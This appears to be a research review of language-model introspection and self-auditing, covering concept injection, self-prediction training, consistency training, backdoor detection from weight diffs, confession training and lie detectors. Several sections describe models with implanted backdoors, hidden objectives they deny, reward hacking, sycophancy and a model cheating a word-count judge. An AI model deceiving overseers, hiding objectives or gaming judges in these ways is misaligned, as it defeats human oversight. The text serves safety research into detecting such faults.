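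In *Latent Introspection* (2026), the experimenters injected a vector but switched it off before the model answered. Qwen2.5-Coder-32B could still detect the injection, so the vector does not need to act on the answer directly. Small models need a different question, because injections make them more likely to say yes to anything. *A mechanistic study of language model introspection* (2026) avoids this problem by injecting the vector at one of ten words and asking the model which word it was. All three models tested beat the 10% expected from guessing. The models did poorly when the experimenters replaced the word with the concept's name instead of injecting the vector, so they were not just picking out an odd word.

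Training greatly improves detection. According to *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, Rivera and Africa (2026) used a small LoRA adapter to reach up to 95.5% detection with no false alarms, and the trained model named 71.2% of new concepts correctly. The low rates without training therefore understate what models can learn to report. But the training may not carry over well to other questions. Fine-tuning a 1-billion-weight Llama model raised its accuracy at finding the altered sentence from 9.6% to 60.6%. Its accuracy at picking which of two sentences had received the stronger injection rose from 30.2% to only 52.2%, close to the 50% expected from guessing.

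Injected vectors are also unnatural, so a model might detect them with a mechanism that reveals little about its normal states. *Interventional Training Reduces Causal Bypass in In-Context Introspection* (2026) provides some evidence against this. The experimenters trained models to report signals from their own processing and found that the components that detect injected anomalies also help to report these signals. They did not train an outsider to predict the reports, so the study does not show whether the models have privileged access.

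### What should count as introspection

In *Does It Make Sense to Speak of Introspection in Large Language Models?* (2025), Comsa and Shanahan proposed a definition of introspection that doesn't require comparing the model with an outsider. A self-report counts if it is accurate and the state it describes helped to cause it. As an example, they had Google's Gemini write a sentence about elephants and then judge whether its sampling temperature was high or low. The model could infer the temperature from how unusual its sentence was, and it sometimes did so correctly.

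Song, Lederman and colleagues (2025), in *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI*, object that this definition is too broad. If someone takes a sleeping person's temperature and shows them the thermometer when they wake, the person can correctly report a fever, but few people would call that introspection. The fever caused the report, but anyone could have made the same report by reading the thermometer.

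They repeated the experiment with four GPT and Gemini models at temperatures from 0 to 2, asking for factual, neutral or "crazy" sentences. The models almost always reported a high temperature after a crazy sentence and a low one after a factual sentence, whatever the real setting. The models were also no better at judging their own temperature than other models given the same prompt and sentence. But temperature is a poor test of whether models can report their internal states. The setting acts on the network's output and is not one of its activations, so the model can only infer the temperature from the text.

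Song and colleagues propose that a process counts as introspection only if it is more reliable than any method a third party could use with the same amount of computation or less. This would exclude the thermometer. Read strictly, it would also exclude the success in *Looking Inward*, because anyone can find the second letter of a model's answer by running the model on the prompt, which is always right and takes about as much computation as asking the model for a prediction. Song and colleagues still cite that study as evidence of privileged access, presumably because the outsiders in it could not run the target model.

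Lindsey's definition falls between the two. Like Comsa and Shanahan's, it requires accuracy and a causal link, but the link must run inside the network, not through text the model has written. The model must also represent that it is in the state, although Lindsey has only indirect evidence of this. Concept injection satisfies the requirement for an internal link but doesn't compare the model with an outsider. An outsider who sees only the prompt can do no better than chance, because the prompt is the same with and without an injection. An outsider who can read the activations and knows the vector could check for it with a single multiplication, probably far more reliably than Opus 4.1, which succeeded 20% of the time. Whether the model has privileged access to the injected concept therefore depends on whether the outsider is allowed to see the activations.

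## How training a network to predict itself changes it

When Binder and colleagues trained models to predict their own answers, the training slightly changed those answers, and the researchers had to correct for this. The effect is hard to avoid because training improves the prediction by adjusting weights that also determine what the network does. The change may also be useful. In *Unexpected Benefits of Self-Modeling in Neural Systems* (2024), Premakumar, Vaiana and colleagues found that small networks became simpler when they were also trained to predict their own activations.

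### Simpler by two measures

Each network classifies its input as usual, but its last layer also outputs a guess â at the n activations a of a layer inside the same network. Training minimizes

L = w_c L_c + (w_s/n) ‖â − a‖²,

where L_c is the ordinary classification loss, and w_c and w_s set how much each task counts. Premakumar and colleagues trained each version ten times and compared it with networks that only classified.

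| Task | Network | Activations to predict | w_s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits (MNIST) | One hidden layer of 64 to 512 units | The hidden layer | 1 to 50 |
| Small photographs (CIFAR-10) | ResNet18 with an added layer of 2,000 units | The added layer and its input | 0.5 to 2 |
| Positive or negative film reviews (IMDB) | Word vectors and a hidden layer of 128 units | The hidden layer | 100 or 500 |

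The first measure of complexity is the spread (standard deviation) of the weights in the last layer. If most of these weights are close to zero, many of the layer's inputs have little effect on its output, so the layer in effect uses fewer weights.

The second measure, the real log canonical threshold (RLCT), is in simple cases half the number of independent directions in which changing the weights increases the loss. For example, suppose a network has two weights, a and b. If its loss is a² + b², the settings whose loss is within ε of the minimum fill a circle whose area is proportional to ε. If its loss is (ab − 1)², they form a thin band along the curve ab = 1, and the area of any stretch of the band shrinks in proportion to √ε. The RLCT is the exponent of ε, so it is 1 in the first case and ½ in the second, where only the product of the weights matters.

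Before measuring, Premakumar and colleagues removed the outputs that predicted activations, so that all the networks had the same structure. Self-prediction lowered both the RLCT and the spread of the weights on all three tasks. The RLCT fell further as w_s increased, except in some small networks that failed to learn. The spread of the weights also usually fell further as w_s increased, but not on CIFAR-10. The paper shows the size of these reductions only in graphs.

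Accuracy improved slightly on the film reviews and stayed the same or fell slightly in most other cases. But the digit networks with 64 or 128 hidden units often failed to learn to classify when w_s was 20 or 50.

The RLCT results are less certain than they look, because Premakumar and colleagues had to estimate the RLCT by random sampling around the trained weights. They chose the sampling settings by looking at the loss curves, and a standard check on the sampling gave lower values than they expected.

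### Predicting better or becoming easier to predict

Both â and a depend on the network's weights, so training can lower the loss by improving the guess or by changing the activations. One hidden unit is enough to show this. Let the input x be 1 or −1, let the unit compute a = wx, and let the network guess â = va. Since x² is always 1, the self-prediction loss is

(va − a)² = (v − 1)²w².

When w = 1 and v = 0, the loss is 1. A gradient step of size 0.1 raises v to 0.2 and lowers w to 0.8, and the loss falls to 0.41. Changing v alone would have lowered it only to 0.64, and the rest of the improvement comes from shrinking the activation.

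If w reaches 0, the activation is 0 for every input, and any v predicts it perfectly. This constant activation is the degenerate solution, much like the all-zero quine. The main task prevents it. Suppose the network's output is simply a, and the correct output is x. The main loss is then (w − 1)², which is 1 when w = 0, because the network gives the same output for both inputs. If the network always guesses zero (v = 0), the combined loss is

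(w − 1)² + s w²,

where s is the weight on self-prediction. The minimum is at w = 1/(1 + s), so w is 0.8 for s = 0.25, 0.5 for s = 1 and 0.1 for s = 9. Too large an s leaves little of the signal that the main task needs, which may be what happened in the small digit networks. (With an adjustable output weight, the network could make up for a small w by amplifying it. The main task then strictly rules out only w = 0.)

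The example also has a solution that requires no simplification. If v = 1, the guess copies the activation, the self-prediction loss is zero, and w can return to 1. The networks of Premakumar and colleagues could also do this, since their last layer receives the hidden activations it has to predict. *Self-prediction acts as an emergent regularizer*, the team's post about the work, reports that the prediction weights W moved towards the identity matrix I, which copies its input, but never reached it.

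They attribute this to local optima in a complicated training landscape. Slow learning could also explain it. The gradient of the self-prediction loss with respect to W is

2(W − I)AAᵀ,

where A holds the activations. If some of the activations are small, the weights that would copy them receive little training. In the one-unit example, the gradient for v is proportional to w², so shrinking the activation also slows down learning to copy it.

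A commenter on the post pointed out that a network could always guess zero or some other fixed vector and shrink its activations to match. Self-prediction would then be a roundabout version of activation regularization, a standard technique that penalizes large activations directly. The team replied that self-prediction also depends on how activations vary together, but agreed that comparing the two methods was worthwhile. Without that comparison, the results show that the extra loss simplifies networks, but not that a network must model itself to become simpler.

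Many systems that learn by predicting their own representations instead avoid collapse to a constant solution by treating the target as a fixed number, so that no gradient reaches it (described in *Reinforcement Learning*, a 2024 overview of that field). Training then rewards only better predictions, which provably prevents collapse in linear networks. But it would also remove the pressure on the network to become easier to predict, which Premakumar and colleagues consider the source of the benefit. Comparing fixed and adjustable targets would test their explanation directly.

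Tomaszewski (2026), in *Can Neural Networks Learn by Experimenting on Themselves?*, used a target that can't move in this way. The system removes or replaces its own components, records the effect, and trains a predictor on the records. In an artificial system of 24 components, increasing the number of tested pairs from 4 to 56 cut the error on untested pairs from 0.0335 to 0.0148. The predictions helped the system choose changes to its own structure, but not significantly more than remembering the measured effects did.

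### Easier for other networks to read

If self-prediction makes a network more regular, it should also be easier for other networks to predict. Farrell, Ziman and Graziano (2024), in *Testing Components of the Attention Schema Theory in Artificial Neural Networks*, tested this with image classifiers. Some classifiers had an extra component that predicted the classifier's own attention, meaning how strongly each part of the image influences the others. A separate reader network received attention patterns from a target network and had to tell real patterns from scrambled ones. Guessing would give 50% accuracy.

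| | Reader predicts its own attention | Reader does not |
|---|---|---|
| Target predicts its own attention | 80.9% | 70.6% |
| Target does not | 54.6% | 52.8% |

Self-prediction made far more difference in the target than in the reader, and it did not improve image classification in either case. Pairs of networks that predicted their own attention cooperated better at colouring in a picture without overlapping, earning an average reward of 2.04, compared with 1.76 for pairs that did not predict it.

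However, the extra component also sets some of the attention scores to zero, and Farrell and colleagues gave the reader these edited scores. The zeros may form patterns that make scrambling easier to notice. A control network that edited its attention without predicting it would show how much of the gain comes from self-prediction.

### When a statement changes the behaviour it describes

Language models can change in a similar way when they learn to describe themselves. In *Strangers to Themselves*, Blandfort and Pawar (2026) fine-tuned models on records of the models' own behaviour. The models got better at predicting that behaviour, but fine-tuning also changed it, so their predictions partly described the models as they were before. The change was a side effect here, since the records were fixed and training didn't reward the models for becoming more predictable.

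A model's statement can also affect its behaviour without any training, for example when the statement stays in the conversation and the model acts on it. Suppose a model states a probability p that it will refuse a certain request, and having said so, it refuses with probability f(p). The statement is accurate only if

p = f(p),

so an accurate self-report is a fixed point of f, just as a quine's weights are a fixed point of copying. Economists studied the same problem with public forecasts long before language models existed. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (2025) cites Grunberg and Modigliani, and Simon, both from 1954.

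Imagine that the model would refuse 40% of the time if nobody asked, and that its statement pulls its behaviour halfway towards what it said. Then

f(p) = 0.5 × 0.4 + 0.5p = 0.2 + 0.5p.

*Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction* (2022) uses rules like f(p) = 0.2 + 0.5p for forecasts that partly fulfil themselves, where f(p) is the actual probability of an event when the forecast is p. A forecast is accurate when f(p) = p, which here gives p = 0.4. A model might instead follow f(p) = 1 − p, refusing less often when it predicts a higher chance of refusal, and then only a prediction of 0.5 is accurate.

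The two models behave very differently if someone measures the refusal rate after each statement and has the model state that rate next time.

| Statement | f(p) = 0.2 + 0.5p | f(p) = 1 − p |
|---|---|---|
| First | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Second | 0.65 | 0.1 |
| Third | 0.525 | 0.9 |
| Fourth | 0.4625 | 0.1 |
| Fifth | 0.43125 | 0.9 |
| Eventually | Settles at 0.4 | Keeps alternating |

The first rule has a slope of 0.5, so the error halves every time, while the second has a slope of −1, so the error changes sign but stays the same size. Stating the average of the previous statement and the measured rate would fix the second case immediately, since the average of 0.9 and 0.1 is 0.5.

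A yes-or-no report may have no accurate answer. If a model always does the opposite of what it says, "I will refuse" and "I won't refuse" are both false. If the model instead states a probability p of refusing, and then refuses with probability f(p), an accurate statement exists as long as f is continuous, meaning that small changes in p cause only small changes in f(p). The difference f(p) − p is at least 0 at p = 0, because f(0) can't be negative, and at most 0 at p = 1, because f(1) can't exceed 1. Since the difference is continuous, it must equal 0 for some p, and a model that states this p is accurate.

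Let f(p) be the rate at which a model refuses after stating that it will refuse with probability p. If f is discontinuous, the model may have no accurate statement to make. For example, a model that refuses 80% of the time after stating a probability below 0.5, and 20% of the time otherwise, is wrong whatever it states. If a model instead refuses at whatever rate it states, f(p) = p for every p and every statement is accurate.

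Even when there is exactly one accurate statement, rewarding good predictions may not lead a model to it. Suppose training penalizes the squared difference between p and what happens, counting a refusal as 1 and anything else as 0. The average penalty is

(p − f(p))² + f(p)(1 − f(p)).

The first term measures inaccuracy, and the second measures how unpredictable the behaviour is. For f(p) = 0.2 + 0.5p, the sum simplifies to 0.2 + 0.1p. The accurate prediction, 0.4, gives a penalty of 0.24, while a prediction of 0 gives 0.20. A model trained this way would learn to output 0, which means it never refuses, and would then refuse 20% of the time. As with the hidden unit, training lowers the loss by making the behaviour easier to predict.

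*Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* (Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues, 2023) studies the general problem. It shows that for yes-or-no outcomes, if a prediction's influence is limited, a suitable scoring rule can bring the best-scoring statement as close to a fixed point as desired. This is impossible with three or more outcomes. Another solution is to treat the outcome probability as fixed when judging each statement, as in training with fixed targets. A statement is then optimal only if it equals the probability it leads to, which is 0.4 in the example.

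### Training for self-consistency

Some researchers want to train language models to match their own descriptions on purpose. Pres, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that ordinary training misses many failures because it scores each answer separately. Flattery, for example, may become visible only when users with different opinions ask the same question. They propose a function φ that scores several answers together, giving 0 if they are consistent and −1 if they are not, and training that makes its average as high as possible. Their eight case studies restate existing methods and new ideas in these terms:

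| Case study | What should agree |
|---|---|
| Sycophancy | Answers to users with different opinions |
| Factual consistency | A newly learned fact and the model's other answers |
| Causal mechanisms | An explanation of the model's internals and the effect of changing its activations |
| Written reasoning | The factors the reasoning calls decisive and what happens when they change |
| Calibration | Stated confidence and the share of correct answers |
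| Finding its own weaknesses | A proposed attack and the model's failure when it receives that attack |
| Scientific hypotheses | A stated rule and the data it should explain |
| Learning from its own feedback | The model's grade for an answer and its tendency to give that answer |

An obvious objection is that a model can become consistent without becoming more honest or better behaved. Suppose it says that it refuses dangerous requests 90% of the time but actually refuses 50%. Training can correct the statement, change the behaviour, or move both. If a share λ of each correction goes to the behaviour and the rest to the statement, both end up at

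0.9λ + 0.5(1 − λ).

The refusal rate is 0.5 for λ = 0, 0.7 for λ = ½ and 0.9 for λ = 1. All three outcomes are perfectly consistent, so consistency alone can't determine which is right. Raising the refusal rate to 90% may be an improvement here, but the same training would make a model more sycophantic if it had falsely described itself as always agreeing with the user. If training only compares a model's statements with one another, they can all agree on a false description while the model's behaviour stays the same.

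Pres and colleagues distinguish between changing descriptions and changing behaviour, and acknowledge that training may settle on what they call degenerate fixed points. For example, a model might become so cautious that it never says anything it could contradict. To prevent this, they suggest training for helpfulness at the same time, or limiting how far the model can move from its original behaviour. They also discuss the risk that strong pressure for consistency may encourage a model to form a stable representation of itself, which could help it recognize when it is being tested. They respond that a model trained to describe itself faithfully might also report its own deceptive intentions, but this assumes that the training works even on a model with a reason to hide them.

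Pres, Ruis and colleagues (2026) tried both directions separately in *Self-CTRL*. In the first experiment, a language model learned to imitate 100 named coins, each with its own probability of heads. For half of the coins, it saw only sequences of flips, never the probability. Consistency training on 40 of those coins then rewarded the model for stating probabilities that fitted the flips it generated. On the ten coins left out of this training, R², the fraction of variance explained, rose from 0.24 to 0.64. A model trained on the true probabilities of the other 90 coins reached 0.62.

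In the second experiment, the model wrote rules describing how it handles sensitive requests, and training changed either the rules or the behaviour. When training changed the rules, a separate auditor model's success at using them to predict refusals rose from 36% to 92%. When training changed the behaviour, failures on HarmBench, a test of harmful requests, fell from 15.0% to 0.5%, and refusals of harmless requests did not rise much.

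The model itself judged whether its behaviour followed the rules, taking the roles of several jurors with different ethical views. It could misunderstand a rule in the same way when judging as when acting, so the result with the separate auditor is stronger evidence. The improvement on HarmBench also depended on the model having stated good rules.

In *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment*, Africa and Mani (2026) applied seven existing consistency training methods to 108 models with deliberately implanted faults, to test what happens when a model starts out badly behaved. These methods mostly train a model to agree with itself across different samples or wordings, not with a description of itself. For the methods that create new training answers, the table shows how often training reduced each fault. It also shows the average effect of a method that instead makes the model's activations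 agree across prompts.

| Implanted fault | Runs in which the fault became less common | Change with the activation method |
|---|---|---|
| Reward hacking (exploiting flaws in how a task is scored) | 63% | −55.2 points |
| Emergent misalignment | 72% | −17.2 points |
| Reliance on misleading cues | 50% | +9.5 points |
| Sycophancy | 25% | +18.8 points |

Africa and Mani suggest that consistency training weakens faults that vary from one answer to the next and strengthens those that are already stable. The reward-hacking models used many different tricks, while the sycophantic models gave much the same praise every time. But training models on their own answers, without selecting for consistency, reduced reward hacking in 70% of runs and barely affected sycophancy. So some of the reduction in reward hacking has little to do with consistency, while the increase in sycophancy seems to come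 from selecting or revising the answers. Sycophancy rose by an average of 19.8 points in Llama models without instruction tuning, and by almost nothing in the instruction-tuned versions.

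## Whether a model can audit itself

Researchers hope that a model, or a reader built from it, could find unwanted behaviours that its developers don't know to test for. So far, introspection adapters and LoRAcles have mostly found behaviours that researchers implanted, and the audit of Claude Opus 4.6 explained a language mix-up whose symptoms were already visible.

A reader can find an unknown behaviour only if the behaviour leaves a trace in the model's weights or activations, the reader turns that trace into a correct description, and it reports that description honestly. If each step works in 80% of cases, the reader finds only 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or 51%, of the behaviours. The reader must also rarely report a behaviour that a model doesn't have, and experimenters can measure this only by including models without the behaviour.

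### Whether the behaviour leaves a trace

Narrow fine-tuning leaves an obvious trace, even when the model is processing unrelated text. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, ran the original and fine-tuned versions of a model on 10,000 random web texts. At each of the first five tokens, they calculated the average difference between the two residual streams,

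δ = average of (h_fine-tuned − h_original).

They then used Patchscopes to find the words that δ brings out, and added δ to the fine-tuned model's activations while it answered ordinary questions. One model had acquired a preference for cats from training on lists of numbers. Its δ brought out "cat", "tiger" and "kitty". With δ added, the model responded to a request for a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist with text about coffee and cats.

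An investigator based on GPT-5, a different model from any of the targets, used these results to work out what 33 test models had learned. Most had learned false facts or bad advice.

| What the investigator had | Identified the broad subject | Also gave most of the details |
|---|---|---|
| Activation differences and 5 questions to the models | 91% | 30% |
| Activation differences only | 82% | 24% |
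| 50 questions to the models | 39% | 1% |

The likely cause is overfitting. If every training example is about baking cakes, the model can lower its loss by always representing cake-baking, whatever the input. Minder and colleagues tested this by resetting the fine-tuned model's activations along δ to the original model's values, leaving all other directions unchanged. For example, if the component along δ was 3.0 in the fine-tuned model and 0.5 in the original, they changed it to 0.5. All three models they tested became worse at predicting the fine-tuning documents, and two became better at predicting ordinary text.

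Faults that arise in ordinary training may therefore be much harder to find than implanted ones. Minder and colleagues found little or no trace of chat tuning, the broad fine-tuning that turns a text predictor into an assistant. When they fine-tuned models on 40,000 documents about a false fact mixed with an equal number of ordinary web texts, no investigator averaged above 2 on a five-point scale, where 2 means naming the broad subject. The models still learned the false facts, though one learned them noticeably less well. So fine-tuning can teach a model something without leaving a trace that this method can detect.

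AuditBench shows a similar pattern. Sheshadri and colleagues gave an investigator five tools that examine a model's internals. On models trained on synthetic documents and given the weaker of two kinds of training against disclosure, these tools raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%. On models trained on example conversations, the rate stayed at about 34%. Half of those conversations were ordinary chats, which may be one reason for the difference.

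### What a simple calculation can decode

Training a language model as a reader is worthwhile only if methods that use less compute can't find the same faults. The main one is singular value decomposition, which W2T applies to adapters. For a matrix that writes to the residual stream, the strongest output direction of its update shows what fine-tuning mainly trained it to write. In *Watch the Weights*, Zhong and Raghunathan (2025) flag inputs whose activations line up unusually well with such directions. On five backdoored models, this caught every triggered prompt. When they decomposed the fine-tuned weights without subtracting the original ones, the method still caught every triggered prompt for two of the models. For two others it caught only 6–7%, less than the roughly 10% of ordinary prompts it flagged by mistake.

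This monitor detects nothing until someone uses the trigger. Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin (2026) avoid this problem in *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* by converting the directions into words. They multiply each direction by a matrix that approximates the effect of the later layers, then list the tokens that score highest. If a model has learned to bring up whales after a trigger, "whale" should be near the top. In 11 of 12 settings, a word for the hidden behaviour was among the first ten. Unlike an auditor, though, the experimenters knew which word to look for.

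Petrowitsch and colleagues also trained control models on the same prompts, including the triggers, but with normal answers. Two of their apparent detections showed up in the controls too. In one, a calculation designed to find triggers ranked the trigger just as high in a control model, where the trigger did nothing, so the calculation had found what the model learned to read rather than what switched on the behaviour.

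Khilar (2026), in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, measured how strongly an update acts on every token in the vocabulary. For two unrelated, harmless fine-tuned versions of the same model, the resulting rankings had a correlation of 0.78, so the raw scores mostly reflect the base model. Khilar therefore compares each token's score with its scores in several harmless versions:

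z = (score − harmless average) / harmless standard deviation.

Suppose one token scores 5.0, but its harmless average is 4.8 with a standard deviation of 0.5, so its z is only 0.4. Another token scores just 2.0, but its harmless average is 0.8 with a standard deviation of 0.2, so its z is 6 and it is the suspicious one. In one test the trigger was "Quartz ledger:", and the method ranked "ledger" first out of 49,152 tokens. Across two small language models, it ranked one of the trigger's tokens first for all 14 ordinary backdoors. Goel and colleagues' mounted reader recovered none of 100 triggers, but those were arbitrary digits in larger models, so the results aren't directly comparable.

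The calculation finds a trace of the trigger rather than the mechanism behind it. When Khilar restored all the weights the method reads to their original values, the backdoor still worked 97% of the time.

A 2026 experiment applied the decomposition to AuditBench, keeping only the strongest direction in each matrix of the update. The resulting model answered 15 questions, and GPT-5 made ten guesses from the answers. The success rate was 85–98% for models trained on documents but only 18–38% for models trained on conversations. Prompting can also work well without access to the weights. Sheshadri and colleagues' best prompting tool reached 58.0% in their published results, close to the 59% for an introspection adapter.

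Any reader tied to a model's coordinates can fail if someone changes those coordinates, even if the model still computes the same function.

A language-model reader can give an auditor more information than a list of words can. The word "whale" doesn't show when the model mentions whales, and no single word describes a habit such as complying with harmful requests. In *Split Personality Training*, Dietz, Wale and colleagues (2026) built a reader from the reward-model sycophant, the test model with 52 habits that exploit a reward model's biases. They trained an adapter that switches on only after the model has answered and then reviews the answer. Half of the answers in their test showed one of the biases.

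| Reviewer | Flawed answers flagged | Normal answers cleared |
|---|---|---|
| The target itself | 0% | 100% |
| Unaltered Llama 3.3 70B | 46.1% | 98.3% |
| The target with the reviewing adapter | 96.6% | 95.3% |

Because researchers invented the biases, an outside model cannot know, for example, that mentioning a country's population in brackets is a sign of one. The adapter's reviews often named the bias and attributed it to the reward model, a connection that introspection adapters never made. But the outside model had no training as a reviewer. Training an outside model on the same reviews would show how much of the 50-point gap comes from the target's own knowledge.

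### Whether the report is honest

Without special training, a model's description of its own behaviour barely predicts what it does. Blandfort and Pawar asked 12 models to predict their own behaviour on nine tests. When the models had only a description of each situation, the correlation between predicted and actual rates was 0.04. The models also predicted rates of harmful behaviour about 15 percentage points lower for themselves than for AI agents in general.

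In *Spilling the Beans*, Li, Phuong and Tan (2026) trained GPT-4.1 to admit simple mistakes. Each of their 770 examples contains a school-level question, a correct or incorrect answer from the model, and a follow-up question about whether the answer was true. The model learned both to give the incorrect answers and to admit them. In the test, they gave it an ordinary task along with an objective to keep secret. For example, while booking flights, it had to choose American Airlines even when other airlines were much cheaper.

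The training carried over well. When asked directly, the model admitted to having a secret objective almost every time it had one. Its F1 score was 0.98, where 1 means no misses and no false alarms. The original model always denied having one and scored 0. Further questions recovered 28–100% of the details, depending on the task. The trained model still pursued the secret objectives as often as before.

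Part of the effect may come from disobedience rather than honesty. The training reduced how often the model followed its developer's instructions in conflicts with the user, from 72% to 61%, and admitting a confidential objective is a kind of disobedience. Li, Phuong and Tan doubt that this explains most of the result, but their tests can't fully separate the two explanations.

In another experiment, the researchers chose hard questions that GPT-4.1 always got wrong, usually with the same answer. Training it to call that answer true, which matched its belief but not the facts, carried over to tests with secret objectives much better than training it to call the answer false. The method thus seems to teach a model to report its beliefs, and such reports can't reveal a fault that the model doesn't represent. This is a serious gap because these tests put the secret objectives in the prompt,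 whereas a model might acquire an unwanted habit in training without being able to describe it.

OpenAI researchers use reinforcement learning for a similar purpose. After a model completes a task, it writes a confession, and a judge model rewards the confession only for honesty. Admitting to cheating doesn't reduce the reward for the task. Barak, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Why We Are Excited About Confessions*, argue that honesty is then the easiest way to earn the confession reward. For example, if a false confession fools the judge half the time, honesty earns more reward on average as long as the judge accepts honest confessions more than half the time. A model that has cheated can usually provide evidence of it easily.

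One test of this used a judge that was bad at counting words. On tasks with strict sentence lengths, the model learned to cheat by writing the required word count after each sentence, whether or not the sentence had that many words. The judge became worse at spotting these failures in the answers, but the model's confessions became more accurate and eventually nearly perfect.

OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* reports that, in tests designed to provoke misbehaviour, the average probability that a model misbehaved and then failed to confess was 4.4%. Because this figure covers all cases, the share of misbehaviour that goes unconfessed can be higher. If a model misbehaved in half of all cases, for example, it would have failed to confess in 8.8% of those. Barak and colleagues add that models are more likely to fail to confess when they broke an instruction out of real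 confusion than on purpose. A model might also answer questions honestly but never mention a problem that nobody asked about.

Depending on its training, a model trained to confess might also confess to things it hasn't done. Li, Phuong and Tan's model falsely admitted to a secret objective in only 0–1% of control cases, and OpenAI's model rarely claimed misbehaviour that hadn't happened, either before or after training. By contrast, introspection adapters often invent behaviours when attached to an unaltered model. This is probably because every model used to train the adapters had something to report, whereas half of Li, Phuong and Tan's examples required the model to say that its answer had been true.

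If a model lies about its behaviour, an auditor could try to detect the lie. Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026), in *Did you lie?*, trained 13 test models that mention a hidden behaviour in their written reasoning but deny it in their answers. They measured balanced accuracy, which is the average of the share of lies and the share of honest answers classified correctly. Three detectors based on activations or answer probabilities scored 0.81–0.85 on lies that a prompt had requested, but only 0.50–0.65 on the trained models, where 0.5 is chance. A judge that read the written reasoning scored 0.82, partly because Cooney and colleagues had selected cases where the reasoning showed the lie.

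They also question whether earlier test models lie at all. A model that denies a behaviour is lying only if it believes it has that behaviour. In seven published families of test models, they found little evidence of such beliefs. One model, supposedly convinced that the user was a woman, still assumed the user was a man in 23% of new situations. If a model like this denies a behaviour, it may have no belief to reveal, in which case making it more honest wouldn't help.

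### Why most alarms can be false

Even an accurate reader produces mostly false alarms when faults are rare. Suppose 1 model in 100 has a certain fault, and the reader flags 90% of the models that have it and 20% of those that don't. The probability that a flagged model has the fault is

(0.01 × 0.90) / (0.01 × 0.90 + 0.99 × 0.20) = 0.009 / 0.207 ≈ 4%.

The same calculation applies to Dietz and colleagues' reviewers, if only 1 answer in 100 is flawed instead of half:

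| Reader | Flawed cases flagged | Normal cases flagged | Share of alarms that are true |
|---|---|---|---|
| The example above | 90% | 20% | 4% |
| The same reader with fewer false alarms | 90% | 1% | 48% |
| The target with the reviewing adapter | 96.6% | 4.7% | 17% |
| Unaltered Llama 3.3 70B | 46.1% | 1.7% | 22% |

In the original test, where half of the answers were flawed, about 95% of the adapter's alarms were correct. When flaws are rare, the outside model's alarms are slightly more likely to be correct than the adapter's, but the outside model misses more than half of the flaws.

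A high share of false alarms matters less if the auditor can check each alarm quickly. An auditor can test a suspected trigger by typing it in, but has no such quick test for a claim about a model's hidden aim. In the worked example, the absence of an alarm lowers the chance of a fault from 1 in 100 to about 1 in 800, provided the reader really catches 90% of faults of that kind.

Measuring a low false-alarm rate takes many harmless models. Khilar's method at first flagged two of six harmless models, then none after adjusting for the overall size of each update. But a method with a 39% false-alarm rate would still have about a 5% chance of flagging none of the six. Showing with similar confidence that the rate is below 1% would take about 300 harmless models with no false alarms.

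### Faults that the reader shares

A second reader reduces errors only if the two readers make different mistakes. If each misses 10% of faults independently, together they miss only 1%, but if both miss the same faults, they still miss 10%.

The main argument against relying on a reader built from the target model is that the reader may share the target's faults. If training has led a model to flatter users, a reader built from that model may treat flattery as normal and not report it. An experiment by Shenoy and colleagues supports this concern. Adapters built on models that already had a hidden behaviour reported it less than half as often as adapters did when an update added the behaviour later.

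But sharing the target's weights doesn't always have this effect. Dietz and colleagues' adapter ran on the flawed model and still found the flaws. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had written the reviews used to train the adapter, so the adapter's standard of good behaviour came from outside the target. This suggests that a reader can use the target's knowledge without adopting its standards.

An outside auditor isn't necessarily independent of the target either. When Blandfort and Pawar showed models the exact test questions, a target's behaviour correlated more strongly with other models' predictions about themselves (0.35) than with the target's own predictions (0.24). Models apparently have similar ideas of how AI assistants behave, so they may also make the same mistakes. Still, when an outside analyst and the target received the same record of the target's past behaviour, the analyst predicted the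 target's behaviour better (a correlation of 0.28, compared with 0.19 for the target).

The usual reply to the shared-fault argument is that testing the reader on known cases can reveal a blind spot, whatever its cause. An auditor can implant flattery in some models, leave others unaltered, and count the reader's hits and false alarms. If the reader can't recognize flattery, its hit rate will be low, and the auditor can use another method to check for flattery.

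Such calibration, for example measuring how often a reader detects implanted flattery, is weak evidence of whether the reader would detect an unfamiliar kind of fault. The narrow fine-tuning used to implant faults may also make them unusually easy to read. Cooney and colleagues point out that researchers have no real examples of the case that worries them most, a highly capable model with harmful aims of its own. Adding a fault to a finished model doesn't reproduce a fault that the reader and target share from their original training. Shenoy and colleagues came closer by implanting the fault first and then building the reader from the altered model, but they tested only two behaviours.
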